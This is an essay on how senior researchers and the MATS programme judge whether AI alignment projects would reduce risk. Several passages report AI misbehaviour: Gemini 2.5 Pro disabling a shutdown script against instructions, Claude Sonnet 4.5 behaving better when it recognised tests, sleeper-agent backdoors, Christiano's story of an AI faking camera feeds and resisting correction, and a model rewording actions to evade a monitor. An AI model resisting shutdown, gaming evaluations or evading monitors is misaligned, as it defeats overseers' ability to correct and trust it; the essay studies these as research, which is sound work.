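# Senior mentorship as a check on whether alignment projects matter

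## What makes an alignment project matter, and why it is hard to tell

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. It includes work on training methods, tests for deception and other misbehaviour, interpretability (understanding what goes on inside a model), and ways to supervise systems whose output people cannot easily check. Much of the concern is about systems more capable than today's. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that funds alignment research, thinks current methods for training and controlling AI will probably be insufficient for future systems.

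Many alignment projects look like useful safety work but have no believable way of making any AI system safer. Results that would expose the problem come late or never, so the field relies on experienced researchers to judge projects early. They do this when mentoring in programmes such as MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) and fellowships at AI companies, and when talking with colleagues.

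A threat model is a specific account of how an AI system could cause serious harm. For example, a model might acquire a goal that nobody intended, recognise when its developers are testing it, behave well in the tests, and act on the goal after release.

A path to impact, often called a "theory of change" in the field, is the chain of steps by which a project's result would reduce a stated risk from AI. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of research agendas, gives one for practical interpretability work, in which researchers quickly build monitoring tools that help detect things like hidden goals. Against the threat model above, the project itself would deliver only the first step, a detector that works on current models. The detector would then have to keep working on the later model that has the hidden goal, the developer would have to run it before release, and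 someone would have to hold the model back when the detector gave a warning.

Research taste is the judgement researchers use to choose problems, experiments and stopping points before results are in. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, it includes deciding which assumptions to test, how to measure progress and when to abandon a line of work. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team at Google DeepMind wanted to know why the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after being instructed to allow the shutdown. They started by reading the model's written reasoning rather than with a laborious analysis of its internals. They guessed that two conflicting instructions were causing the behaviour, and reworded the prompt so that shutdown took precedence.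 They ended the investigation when the model then complied every time.

### Three questions about one project

People who assess a project often treat three questions as one: whether its experiments or arguments support its conclusion, whether it is new, and whether its success would reduce a risk. Only the third requires a path to impact. Funders can assess these questions separately. UK AISI judged more than 800 applications to its Alignment Project on relevance and innovation as separate criteria, alongside feasibility, actionability and the capability of the team. It then worked with the 101 shortlisted applicants to sharpen their theories of change, which suggests that even strong proposals had not fully worked these out.

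Robustness research, which tries to keep models well behaved under attack, shows how a project can be original and technically sound but still not matter. Suppose a team designs a defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI system reads. The idea is original, the statistics are correct, and the defence beats its predecessors on the standard benchmark. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study of how well people and AI models judge safety proposals, used a research question in which such benchmark scores stay high while attacks that look nothing like the test set succeed in deployment. An AI model wrote the question, so it doesn't document a particular incident. The pattern is still plausible, because a fixed test set contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of, and real attackers can invent others.

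In one documented case from interpretability, Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept a person can recognise. The autoencoders were usually scored on how faithfully they reproduced the original activity while using few features, and new designs improved that score. But the team could not say what a lower, non-zero error allowed anyone to do, or how low the error had to be.

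The team learned far more from tasks with a clearer purpose. It had predicted that a classifier built on these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but the classifier mostly did not. Results were similarly poor on unlearning, the removal of unwanted knowledge from a model. The autoencoders did help uncover things that researchers had not known to look for, including a hidden goal. But the team concluded that the autoencoders did not justify the field's level of investment, and it cut back its work on them. An earlier critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), had argued that most work on the inner mechanisms of models was not even aimed at being useful. This critique raised the third question in time, but experienced researchers still went ahead and, by their own account, measured the wrong thing.

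Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the idea that a project should have to answer the third question in advance. In a comment on the essay, he argued that a theory of change is nearly impossible to identify beforehand for the most important breakthroughs, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. Nanda and colleagues agree that some fraction of the field should follow its curiosity, but they expect such work to be over-represented relative to its value because so many researchers find it the most appealing kind. As a compromise, they suggest exploring for a fixed period and then looking for a concrete task on which the insights help. That seems right for screening projects too, since strictly requiring a path to impact from the start would turn away foundational work along with work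 that has little value.

### Why the answer comes late

Peer review is somewhat successful at testing whether research is sound and novel, but much less so at testing whether a result reduces a risk. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a comparison of AI safety and AI ethics research, examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 93.8% relied on automated metrics, 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% audited one. The study is concerned with the neglect of harm to Black communities, and a paper can help reduce a risk without involving a deployed system. Still, reviewers cannot tell from benchmark scores alone whether the benchmark tracks the danger.

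Citations record what other researchers take up. *TastyBench*, which tries to measure research taste in AI models, used how quickly a paper gathers citations as a proxy for a good choice of project, and describes this proxy as probably flawed. The field put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders, for example, and follow-up papers would have cited the earlier ones whether or not the work made anything safer. Mentorship programmes nonetheless report what they can count. MATS lists more than 215 publications in four years and more than 17,000 citations. Anthropic reports that over 65% of the participants in its fellowship have published work from it. These figures are respectable signs of competent research, but they do not show whether any risk went down.

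A more persistent difficulty is that the systems of concern may not exist yet. Nanda and colleagues expect future models to differ in kind from today's, so they think researchers can rarely study their real target directly. Researchers instead work on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on present models that stand in for the target. Similarly, Baig and colleagues point out that research based on forecasts of future AI risks has no ground truth to check against. If the harm never comes, it will also be hard to say which piece of work prevented it.

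How much this matters depends on the type of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a metric. Some resembles ordinary experimental science, where people have a fairly strong record of telling good work from bad because they can make predictions and run further experiments. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people rely on thought and argument, without a result that settles the matter. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research in the experimental group and is fairly optimistic about evaluating it, though he notes that people disagree about which existing alignment work is good.

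Carlsmith's optimism covers less than it seems to. An experiment can settle whether a detector works on a present model, but whether it would reduce the risk from a later model is largely a conceptual question, even when every step of the project is empirical. He regards a safety case, the overall argument that a system is safe enough, as at least partly conceptual.

Some alignment failures can be measured quickly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, point out that public benchmarks already cover deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). In their experiments, AI systems acting as researchers proposed training methods that significantly reduced ten such failures. A senior mentor's opinion presumably adds less to projects of this kind.

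But a benchmark can stop measuring what its designers intended. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved better when it recognised one. Researchers at the company partly suppressed that recognition by altering the model's internal activity, and the rate rose to roughly 8%, as Nanda and colleagues recount. A training project judged only by the falling score would have looked like a complete success.

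### Where senior judgement can act

Most projects have no quick and trustworthy measure of whether they matter, so the judgement is left to people who have seen many projects succeed and fail. In a mentored fellowship, a less experienced researcher, the fellow, works under a senior one for a limited period. MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme ran for ten weeks, with at least an hour a week between fellow and mentor. A company residency, which Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) both call a fellowship, supports outside researchers for a few months while they work on safety questions the company has made a priority. In informal review, a researcher asks an experienced colleague outside such a programme for an opinion on a draft proposal or on a project that may have strayed from its purpose.

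In each setting the senior person may be screening or teaching. Screening means using a judgement to stop, change or approve a project, while teaching changes the person who does it. The two often happen together. For example, halfway through the research phase of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS required every fellow to write a plan that ran from a threat model to a theory of change to a project. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the plans were meant to develop fellows' sense of strategy and help them write grant proposals. Ten former fellows graded the plans, and the grades occasionally informed decisions about who could stay on.

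A mentor's success at teaching fellows is poor evidence of success at checking whether their projects matter, and vice versa. A fellow can learn a great deal from a project that will never reduce a risk, and a mentor can end a bad project without teaching the fellow anything. Fellows in that cohort rated their own improvement in research taste at 1.35 points out of ten on average, which even at face value is evidence only about teaching. The two jobs can also interfere with each other, since people tend to hide difficulties from whoever grades them. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* (2023) gives this as one reason the programme separated support from evaluation, so that fellows could take problems to support staff that they would not take to their mentor.

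Screening can happen at four moments. The first is the choice of mentors, which settles much of what follows because a mentor brings a research direction, with shared assumptions about which problems matter and how to attack them. The second is the choice of people and projects. The third is during the work, when the mentor can use meetings and written plans to redirect the project or end it. The fourth is when a programme or funder decides whether the work should continue past its first term. Baig and colleagues note that a poor initial direction can waste substantial time, so there is a case for screening hard at the start. But that is also when there is the least evidence about whether a project is worthwhile. By the time results arrive, the fellow has put weeks into the project and has reasons to defend it.

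### What the check requires

Senior judgement works as a check only if three conditions hold. The first, which is less certain than it sounds, is that senior researchers judge better than the alternatives, which include the author's own opinion, the publication record and, increasingly, an AI model's opinion. Baig and colleagues asked ten safety researchers to score research proposals. The preferences implied by their first, individual scores matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, which is about chance. After discussion in pairs, and counting only the judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident, agreement rose to 68%. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, and the researchers had between six months and four years of experience in the field, so the result is more a reason to be wary of quick opinions than a measurement of senior judgement. On the final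 set of comparisons, the best AI model in the study scored 60%, against an estimated 77% for people.

Senior mentors also need time to judge whether a project matters. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* identifies mentor time as the programme's limiting constraint, and an hour a week leaves little time to question a project's path to impact after mentor and fellow have discussed the latest experiment.

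The remaining condition is that mentors don't all make the same errors. A researcher whose idea one mentor wrongly rejects can take it to another, but this helps only if the second wouldn't reject it for the same reason. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford researcher describes watching text generation go from a niche topic to something that practically defines AI, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) go from deeply unfashionable to the most sought-after topic in 2022, seemingly overnight. This history left the researcher reluctant to dismiss whole areas, for fear of steering people away from topics that turn out to be significant. If every senior researcher had dismissed reinforcement learning in 2021, a student with a good idea about it would have had nobody to take it to.

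## How experienced researchers judge a proposed project

A senior researcher often first sees a project as a short written proposal. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic who has supervised MATS fellows, described his routine in a 2024 interview, *How I select alignment research projects*. He writes two pages on the problem, why it matters, a possible solution and the experiments he would run. He then sends them to people whose views on AI safety he respects, and to others who know how hard the experiments would be. He finds that the most relevant reply at that stage is often that the project wouldn't be very important even if it succeeded completely. He credits Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, with especially good feedback of this kind.

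A reviewer can judge whether a project would matter before anyone has run an experiment, because the judgment assumes that all the results come out as hoped. The field has no agreed form for such a review, but roughly the same five questions recur in senior researchers' accounts of it.

### The questions

Reviewers start with the threat model because they can't judge a project's relevance without one. In *How (not) to choose a research project*, three MATS participants recount their 2022 plan to devise a better version of information theory, the mathematics of how much you can learn about one thing from another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, asked them for a concrete example of how this would solve alignment. They didn't have a good one, and they dropped the project.

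Next, the reviewer traces the path to impact and asks at each step what else would have to be true. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) turns much of this into a questionnaire that researchers can fill in about their own work. One item asks for a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. Another asks whether the approach greatly reduces capability or economic usefulness, because competing developers may then decline to adopt it. In the paper's completed example, on adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it, the answer to the second question is yes. The method lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs and raised training costs, and most people who used image classifiers in practice did not use it.

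Someone also has to act on the result, so the reviewer asks who would act differently, and how, after each possible outcome. If a developer would release a model regardless of the test result, the test can't lower the risk from releasing it, however accurate it is. The reviewer can also use the answer to decide whom to consult. For a demonstration meant for policymakers, for example, Perez would ask people in close touch with them.

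Experienced researchers also consider a project's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Another team may be about to do the same work. Perez recommends talking to them for half an hour, and says that their problem is almost always somewhat different. If it is the same and they have already made progress, he would join them or work on something else. The problem may also be solved without safety researchers, because developers want it solved for commercial reasons or because more capable models stop having it.

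Finally, the reviewer looks for the quickest experiment that could show the idea won't work. Perez sees it as a warning sign if an experiment takes more than a day, because he can't run it overnight and adjust in the morning. He is also wary if the first experiment needs a month of preparation. He allows exceptions, and thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback may have been one. This method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and plausibly took many months of staff time to set up. Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind advises starting with the simplest methods, as it did when studying Gemini's shutdown behaviour, and adding complexity only if those fail. Nanda also suggests asking how surprising it would be to spend a month on the idea and find nothing interesting.

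### Working forward from experiments

Experienced researchers disagree about where to begin. Perez works both forward and backward, but he thinks alignment researchers probably underrate working forward, which means trying something quick in an area that seems relevant and then working out which problem the result might help with. He once woke up with an idea for a question that might reveal whether a language model knows when someone is testing it. He knew that other researchers cared about this ability, though he hadn't ranked it against other problems or spent half a day reading about it. He tried the question on some models and saw something interesting, and only after that did he have enough detail for a useful conversation about whether the direction was important.

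Perez thinks that in many areas of alignment, nobody has yet turned a familiar idea into an experiment. A quick trial may take only a few hours, so little time is lost if the direction turns out not to matter, and each new generation of models raises questions that nobody has tried to answer. Perez also says that his own intuitions about alignment aren't particularly strong, and that having colleagues with reasonable ones leads him to better problems. Much of the judgement about importance therefore comes from the people around him. A newcomer without such colleagues can run the same experiments but has nobody to correct their choice of problem. Perez expects a purely forward-working approach to serve junior researchers less well unless a mentor supplies or checks the direction.

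John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has also mentored at MATS, objected to the method in a comment on the interview. He described it as working forward from whatever seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. He expected it to produce publications that people discuss but that have almost no counterfactual impact. He argued that someone else would probably have done something similar, and that the results were unlikely to change how people think about AI or build it.

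Perez replied that people who don't like his research should ignore his advice on choosing projects. He accepted that working forward is controversial on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, though less so among machine learning researchers. He argued that some existing research agendas are at least somewhat promising and have too few people carrying them out, so a fast team could double the amount of good work on one of them. He agreed that his approach is wrong for anyone who thinks the existing agendas are poor or already get more work than they deserve. He guessed that the disagreement was partly about whether alignment is short of ideas or of people to execute them.

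Under this reply, a forward-working project is only as valuable as the agenda around it, so somebody still has to judge the agenda, and quick experiments can't do that. But Wentworth's objection also depends on a guess that somebody else would have done the work. A reviewer can check that guess for a particular project, and it is probably wrong for an agenda with four people on it.

Perez has worked backward too. His team's study of "sleeper agents" found that safety training sometimes fails to remove hidden bad behaviour from a model. During that project, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about what kind of failure they should demonstrate, a question they could not have answered by experiment.

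### Working backward from the hard problem

People regularly ask Wentworth what he thinks of their project ideas, and *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022) sets out what he looks for. Above all, he asks whether a project tackles the hard parts of alignment or looks for a clever way around them. His examples of hard parts are understanding agency (roughly, what it is for a system to pursue goals) and understanding what goes on inside neural networks. He argues that when a workaround fails, years of work leave the field no closer to solving the hard parts.

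Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, strongly influenced this idea. He used to ask colleagues what the important problems in their field were, and after a week or so he would ask which important problems they were working on. *Research Hamming Questions* quotes him as eventually asking why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important and wouldn't lead to anything important.

Wentworth also wants researchers to have an intuitive story of what they expect to find. He thinks a project should typically focus mainly on finding a precise version of each vague concept in that story. He treats it as a red flag if researchers look only at a model's behaviour and never at its internal structure.

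This is hard advice for a beginner to follow. *How (not) to choose a research project* describes how three people working under Wentworth began by looking for the single most important problem in alignment. They drew a tree with alignment at the top and, beneath each problem, the further problems that make it hard. They struggled to get project ideas this way, and decided they couldn't know which problem was most important without doing some research first. They came to think it better to identify several very important problems and work on whichever one they had a clever idea for, provided they could get frequent results.

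Another objection, from a reader of Wentworth's post, is that a hard part may be impossible as stated, in which case the useful project is to prove that or to reframe the problem. Ngo's objection about Newton and Darwin, in his comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, also applies here. He added that they would have been even worse off if they had considered only plans they expected to work within ten years. But Wentworth's version is less strict than this suggests, because he allows the intuitive story to be abstract and thinks it gives useful direction even if it turns out to be wrong.

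### Testing an idea against the worst case

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano describes a way to judge proposed alignment methods that needs no experiments at first. He alternates between thinking of a training method that might work and thinking of a plausible story in which the method produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough for him to rule the method out, even if he can't say how likely it is.

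In Christiano's first example, an AI predicts what its cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan that they would rate highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that quietly gathers resources and uses them to show the cameras a convincing fake scene, which people rate above any real outcome. Christiano doesn't know whether or when this would happen. But the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world, so he looks for a method that would work even in that case, such as giving the raters AI assistants to point out consequences they have missed. Then he looks for a story in which the assistants fail too.

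He also tests the stories. In one of them, an AI models the world atom by atom, so people can't find anything they care about in its description. He found this inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of physics that includes the computer itself. He did not find this problem in a more modest version, where the AI's concepts are only unfamiliar to people, and he went back to improving the method.

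Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell such a story. He likes the approach partly because thinking of one failure is often quicker than finding out how a method behaves in practice. The test is also very strict. Many measures that would lower the risk somewhat still fail in the worst case, and a reviewer who used the test as a veto would reject them all. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter, and he wanted both kinds of work to continue in parallel.

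For an ordinary empirical proposal, the test is more useful for starting a discussion. The reviewer assumes the project succeeds and describes how the model could still deceive its developers. The author can then say whether the project was meant to prevent that.

### Why this judgement is slow to learn

Nanda compares learning research taste to training a neural network, which performs badly at first and needs a lot of data. A researcher who designs an experiment or interprets a graph often finds out within minutes or days whether the decision was good. Someone who chooses a research problem may not find out for months or years, so they have only a few past choices to learn from. Nanda also warns that people generally become confident in their intuitions well before the intuitions are right.

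Chris Olah, in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), suggests borrowing a mentor's judgement to speed this up. The researcher writes a list of ideas, the mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and they discuss the ratings the researcher still disagrees with after some reflection. Olah calls this a "cheap proxy" for testing an idea, which often takes months. A rating is less reliable than doing the project, but a mentor can rate twenty ideas in one sitting. Nanda recommends that researchers first rate the ideas privately. He also suggests that before meetings they write down what they expect the mentor to say, then ask about the reasoning behind anything that surprises them.

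The exercise directly teaches people to predict their mentor's judgments, so its value depends on the mentor's taste. Olah quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who disagrees with relying on mentors this way. Szegedy thinks most of his research errors came from listening to respected mentors' criticisms, and that most of his best work began as ideas that everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since researchers who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

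Alignment mentors have rarely found out which projects reduced a risk, so they have better grounds for saying that an experiment will be inconclusive than for saying that a problem doesn't matter.

### One proposal and two reviewers

In a hypothetical proposal, two researchers want to spend three months building a benchmark of 2,000 questions. Each question appears in its original form and in several slightly altered ones, with typos, synonyms or reordered clauses. A language model's score is the share of questions it still answers correctly after the changes. The researchers call this alignment work, arguing that a typo shouldn't change how a well-aligned model behaves.

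The proposal doesn't name a threat model, but a reviewer can suggest two. People might reword dangerous requests to get past a model's refusals. Or developers might train an AI system to get high scores from another model that stands in for human values, and the system might learn to exploit that model's mistakes. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* gives the second threat as its main reason for working on robustness. Neither attacker would have to stick to small changes. Someone who wants help with a weapon can rewrite the whole request, and the paper warns that future attacks could be unforeseen and even perceptible to people.

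The path to impact therefore fails at its first step, because a good score wouldn't show that a model resists the attacks that matter. It is also unclear who would act on the score. A developer might use it to improve a product for customers who make typos, but it is hard to imagine anyone delaying a release because of it.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on whether progress would happen anyway. The researchers combined the results of twelve standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then measured how closely the models' ranking on various safety benchmarks matched their ranking on capability. AdvGLUE, an existing benchmark that alters questions with typos, word replacements and paraphrases, had a correlation of 65.5%, where 100% would mean an identical ranking. The corresponding questions without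 these changes had a correlation of 61.7%, so the changes hardly made the benchmark measure anything new. A version with stronger attacks had a correlation of 45.8%.

By contrast, three sets of jailbreaks gave negative correlations, between −28% and −43%, meaning that more capable models tended to resist them less well. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and a correlation can't show why a score rises. Still, developers would probably raise scores on the invented benchmark just by building more capable models. The researchers could check this in a day or two by altering a hundred questions and trying them on several models of different ability.

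A reviewer who works forward, as Perez often does, would like that the experiments are fast and that many people take robustness seriously. Perez was working on robustness in 2024 because he expected jailbreaks to soon cause real harm. This reviewer might suggest spending two days on the idea before committing three months, and including some requests that the models normally refuse. If small changes make the models comply, the researchers should pursue that result, but they should do something else if the changes only cause wrong answers to trivia questions. They should read earlier work first, as Perez advises for robustness in image models.

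A reviewer who works backward, like Wentworth, would ask which hard part of alignment the benchmark addresses. They would probably conclude that it addresses none, because it measures only behaviour and a model with a hidden goal could answer every question correctly. Christiano's test gives the same result almost at once. The reviewer would reject the proposal even if the researchers added more questions or improved the statistics.

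*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* defends work on small changes in its completed questionnaire on adversarial training. It acknowledges that small distortions may turn out to be irrelevant, but argues that researchers could later apply the same training method to other kinds of attack. This is a reasonable argument for inventing a training method, but it gives little support to writing a fixed list of altered questions, which the researchers would have to rewrite for each new kind of attack.

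The researchers could keep their skills and much of their code by changing what they attack. Suppose a company uses one AI model as a monitor that reads what a second model does and flags anything dangerous. The second model might try to do something its developers would forbid, and word its actions so that the monitor misses them. To test this, the researchers would take records of harmful actions that the monitor catches and let a capable model rewrite them freely, as long as the harmful action stays the same. They would then measure how quickly detection falls as the rewriting model gets more attempts, keeping typos and synonyms as the weakest attack for comparison.

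To check that somebody can act on the result, the researchers ask the people who run the monitor what detection rate they need and what they would do if the monitor fell short, such as sending more actions to human reviewers. If those people have no answer, the researchers have learned before starting that nobody is waiting for the result. The researchers also ask whether the company already runs such tests. A first trial might need twenty records and a few days.

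The forward-working reviewer would probably tell them to start. The backward-working reviewer might still object that a better monitor doesn't make the other model any more trustworthy, and that later models may find evasions that today's can't. But the two reviewers would now be arguing about how much a particular path to impact is worth.

### How a weak judgement shows

Both reviewers of the invented benchmark could be wrong, but they give reasons that its authors can check. If a reviewer calls a proposal promising without naming a threat model, the authors can't tell what it is supposed to help with. Rejections can be just as uninformative. "This avoids the hard part" is useful only if the reviewer says what the hard part is and how the project avoids it.

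It is easy to mistake praise of a team's skill for an answer about whether its project matters. For example, a reviewer asked whether a benchmark matters might reply that the team is strong, the design is clean and a good conference would accept the paper.

Praise can also mislead when it only compares a project with others. *How (not) to choose a research project* describes three participants whose first idea was a general method for finding exact definitions of intuitive concepts such as roundness, which they hoped would later work for concepts such as agency. They were excited when Wentworth told them it was the best idea he had heard yet, but they later concluded that it was a really silly thing to work on. They explained in a footnote that theirs was among the first projects in the cohort that he had looked at, and that the others were even worse.

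## How MATS chooses mentors, fellows and projects

Most newcomers can't simply ask Perez or Wentworth whether a project is worth doing. When they do get a senior researcher's opinion, it is often because a programme has paired them with that researcher. The programme has therefore chosen whose opinion they hear, and MATS has described in some detail how it makes that choice.

MATS is a charity that pays its fellows to do full-time research for ten to twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. The name now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. MATS began in late 2021 with a research pilot for about five people nominated from an introductory course on AI safety. Ryan Kidd, now co-executive director, was one of them and recounted the history in a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI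 Safety Research Community*.

The programme has grown quickly. The winter 2023–24 cohort had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, according to its organisers, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. For summer 2026, MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest cohort up to then. It also moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. In all, 631 researchers have taken part, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

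People apply to one or more of seven tracks, broad areas such as empirical research, theory or biosecurity. Each track contains several streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared agenda. Fellows therefore take on an agenda when they join a stream, usually before they have a project.

### The chain of trust

MATS staff don't try to decide themselves which alignment research is worth doing. In *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, they wrote that defining good alignment research was very complicated and deserved its own post. Kidd compares the organisation to an index fund and says it treats many theories of change as valid.

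Staff rely instead on a sequence of judgements that MATS calls a "chain of trust". They choose expert advisors from across the field, the advisors rate mentor applicants, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose specific projects. Staff oversee every stage. They hope to reach reasonable decisions this way even about research they don't know well enough to judge.

Advisors are a fairly recent addition. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* listed an advisory board for choosing mentors as a planned change. For the winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people applied to be mentors. Together they wanted about 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept 80.

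To find advisors, staff listed about 100 candidates, narrowed the list to about 30 and invited them all. The 12 who were available formed the panel. They worked at AI safety non-profits, on the safety teams of large AI companies, at policy think-tanks and at grantmakers.

The prospective mentors had described their field, their research and mentoring experience, the projects they might supervise and the number of fellows they could take. Advisors mostly rated applicants in areas they knew. For each applicant, they could give an overall rating from 1 to 10, a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, their confidence in the rating, any conflict of interest, and notes. The median applicant received four reviews, and all received at least three except one late applicant, who received one.

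Staff then looked mainly at the average ratings, allowing for confidence and conflicts of interest. As a rule of thumb, they accepted everyone at 7 or above. They also accepted some people between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because they suspected that the advisors as a group had biases. In neglected areas they paid special attention to the advisors who specialised there, so a decision could depend on one person's opinion. For example, only one of the twelve advisors worked on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of agency.

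Averaging the scores disadvantages mentors who divide opinion. Suppose four advisors give a mentor 9, 9, 5 and 4. Two of them think the work is outstanding, but the average is 6.75, so the mentor gets in only if staff decide that the cohort needs that kind of research. A mentor with four 7s gets in automatically. The rule protects fellows from mentors whom most experts consider mediocre, but it leaves unusual agendas dependent on the staff's discretion, even though staff set up the panel to avoid relying on their own judgement of research.

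MATS also set the thresholds partly to end up with about 80 fellows, so a 7 is not a fixed standard that an agenda has to meet. Staff made exceptions, including for one mentor very prominent in the field, whom they accepted after they had expected to finalise the numbers. Some other mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, so staff gave places to colleagues and went to the waiting list. They finished with 38 mentors and 77 fellows.

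MATS wanted the advisors' views on both the quality of research directions and how good the mentors were at mentoring, but advisors gave each mentor a single overall rating. An 8 could mean that the person's agenda addresses a serious risk, or that the person publishes careful papers and looks after students well. Some advisors presumably explained which they meant in their notes, and staff consulted these for borderline cases.

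The panel has since grown. In January 2026, Kidd described it as a committee of 20 to 40 researchers, strategists and heads of organisations, whose feedback largely determines who becomes a mentor. MATS still adds some mentors for diversity, which Kidd again explained by saying that the committee might be biased in some ways.

### The dispute over anonymous advisors

When MATS first described this procedure, it gave the advisors' fields and the kinds of organisation they worked for, but not their names. A commenter objected that nobody could judge a panel from such statistics, because knowing that an advisor has worked at a large AI company, or is interested in a particular research area, is very little help in deciding whether to trust their ratings. The commenter wanted names, which would also make somebody accountable.

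MATS replied that it had promised not to name the advisors without their consent. It compared the system to anonymous peer review, in which reviewers can be frank without fearing reprisals and everyone else relies on the editors, in this case the MATS team and its main funders. The commenter agreed that the trade-off was messy but suggested letting advisors choose to be public, as some of those who recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund had done. The commenter added that anonymous peer review is recent in the history of science, and didn't think its record was good.

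MATS later named ten of the twelve advisors; the other two had asked not to be named. The ten included Perez, Nanda, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The same ten advised on the summer 2025 cohort, for which MATS named five more advisors. In that round, 115 people applied to be mentors.

Naming the advisors answers part of the objection, because anyone can now read what they have written and judge their taste. But the individual ratings remain private, so if an agenda turns out to be worthless, outsiders can't tell which advisors supported it or whether the same advisors have been wrong before. There are good reasons for this privacy in a small field, where an advisor may be rating a friend, a colleague or a future employer. Several of the advisors are also MATS mentors. MATS disregarded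 any ratings that advisors gave themselves, but it is much harder to correct for an advisor's honest preference for people who work the way they do.

### What rising selectivity shows

MATS has become more competitive for both mentors and fellows. In a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd reported that MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 and 27% for winter 2026. It accepted 33% of prospective fellows in summer 2022, the first time anyone could apply, and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% excluding people who didn't finish the application.

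These figures show how many people want a place, but they are weak evidence of how well MATS chooses among applicants. Kidd gave the figures in reply to Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka had complained that by the end of a MATS programme half of the fellows "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk", meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Habryka answered Kidd that he would expect a falling acceptance rate if the programme was attracting people who mainly wanted its prestige.

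Kidd thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong, but he agreed that a growing number of mentors care mainly about whether someone can carry out research, usually machine learning experiments, rather than how much they know about AI safety strategy. He considers this a good thing. But in the interview, he said that selection puts little emphasis on broad knowledge of the field, mostly because mentors don't ask for it, and that this may be a weakness. He worried about fellows who begin a project and then realise they have no idea how it fits into anything.

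In its advice for applicants, MATS asks for familiarity with AI risk models and a commitment to reducing catastrophic risk. But if mentors choose mostly on technical skill, some fellows will arrive unable to say which threat model their project addresses. Such fellows can still do useful work under a mentor who has thought about the threat model, but they would find it hard to notice if the mentor hadn't.

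### Centralised admissions in 2026

Until recently, each stream largely ran its own selection. As late as 2025, applicants might be given a coding test, an interview or neither, and MATS warned them in *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* that the process was not standardised. MATS introduced a central review in summer 2026. The details come from MATS (2026), an unsigned May 2026 analysis of the programme's admissions data.

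About 2,200 people applied. A language model first filtered out those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. Language models then scored the remaining applications against written criteria, and for the empirical track they combined the scores into one number. One part of the analysis, MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, sets out the formula:

Composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

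Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. The formula also multiplied the research score by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on whether the applicant's experience was directly related, adjacent or distant to the streams they wanted to join. Someone who scored 4 on everything would get a composite of 4.0 with directly related experience and 3.2 with distant experience. This "relevance multiplier" measures only how closely the applicant's past work resembles the stream's, not whether the stream's research would reduce a risk.

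Roughly the top 600 reached the final stage, where they applied to particular streams and the mentors ranked the people they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 initial applicants.

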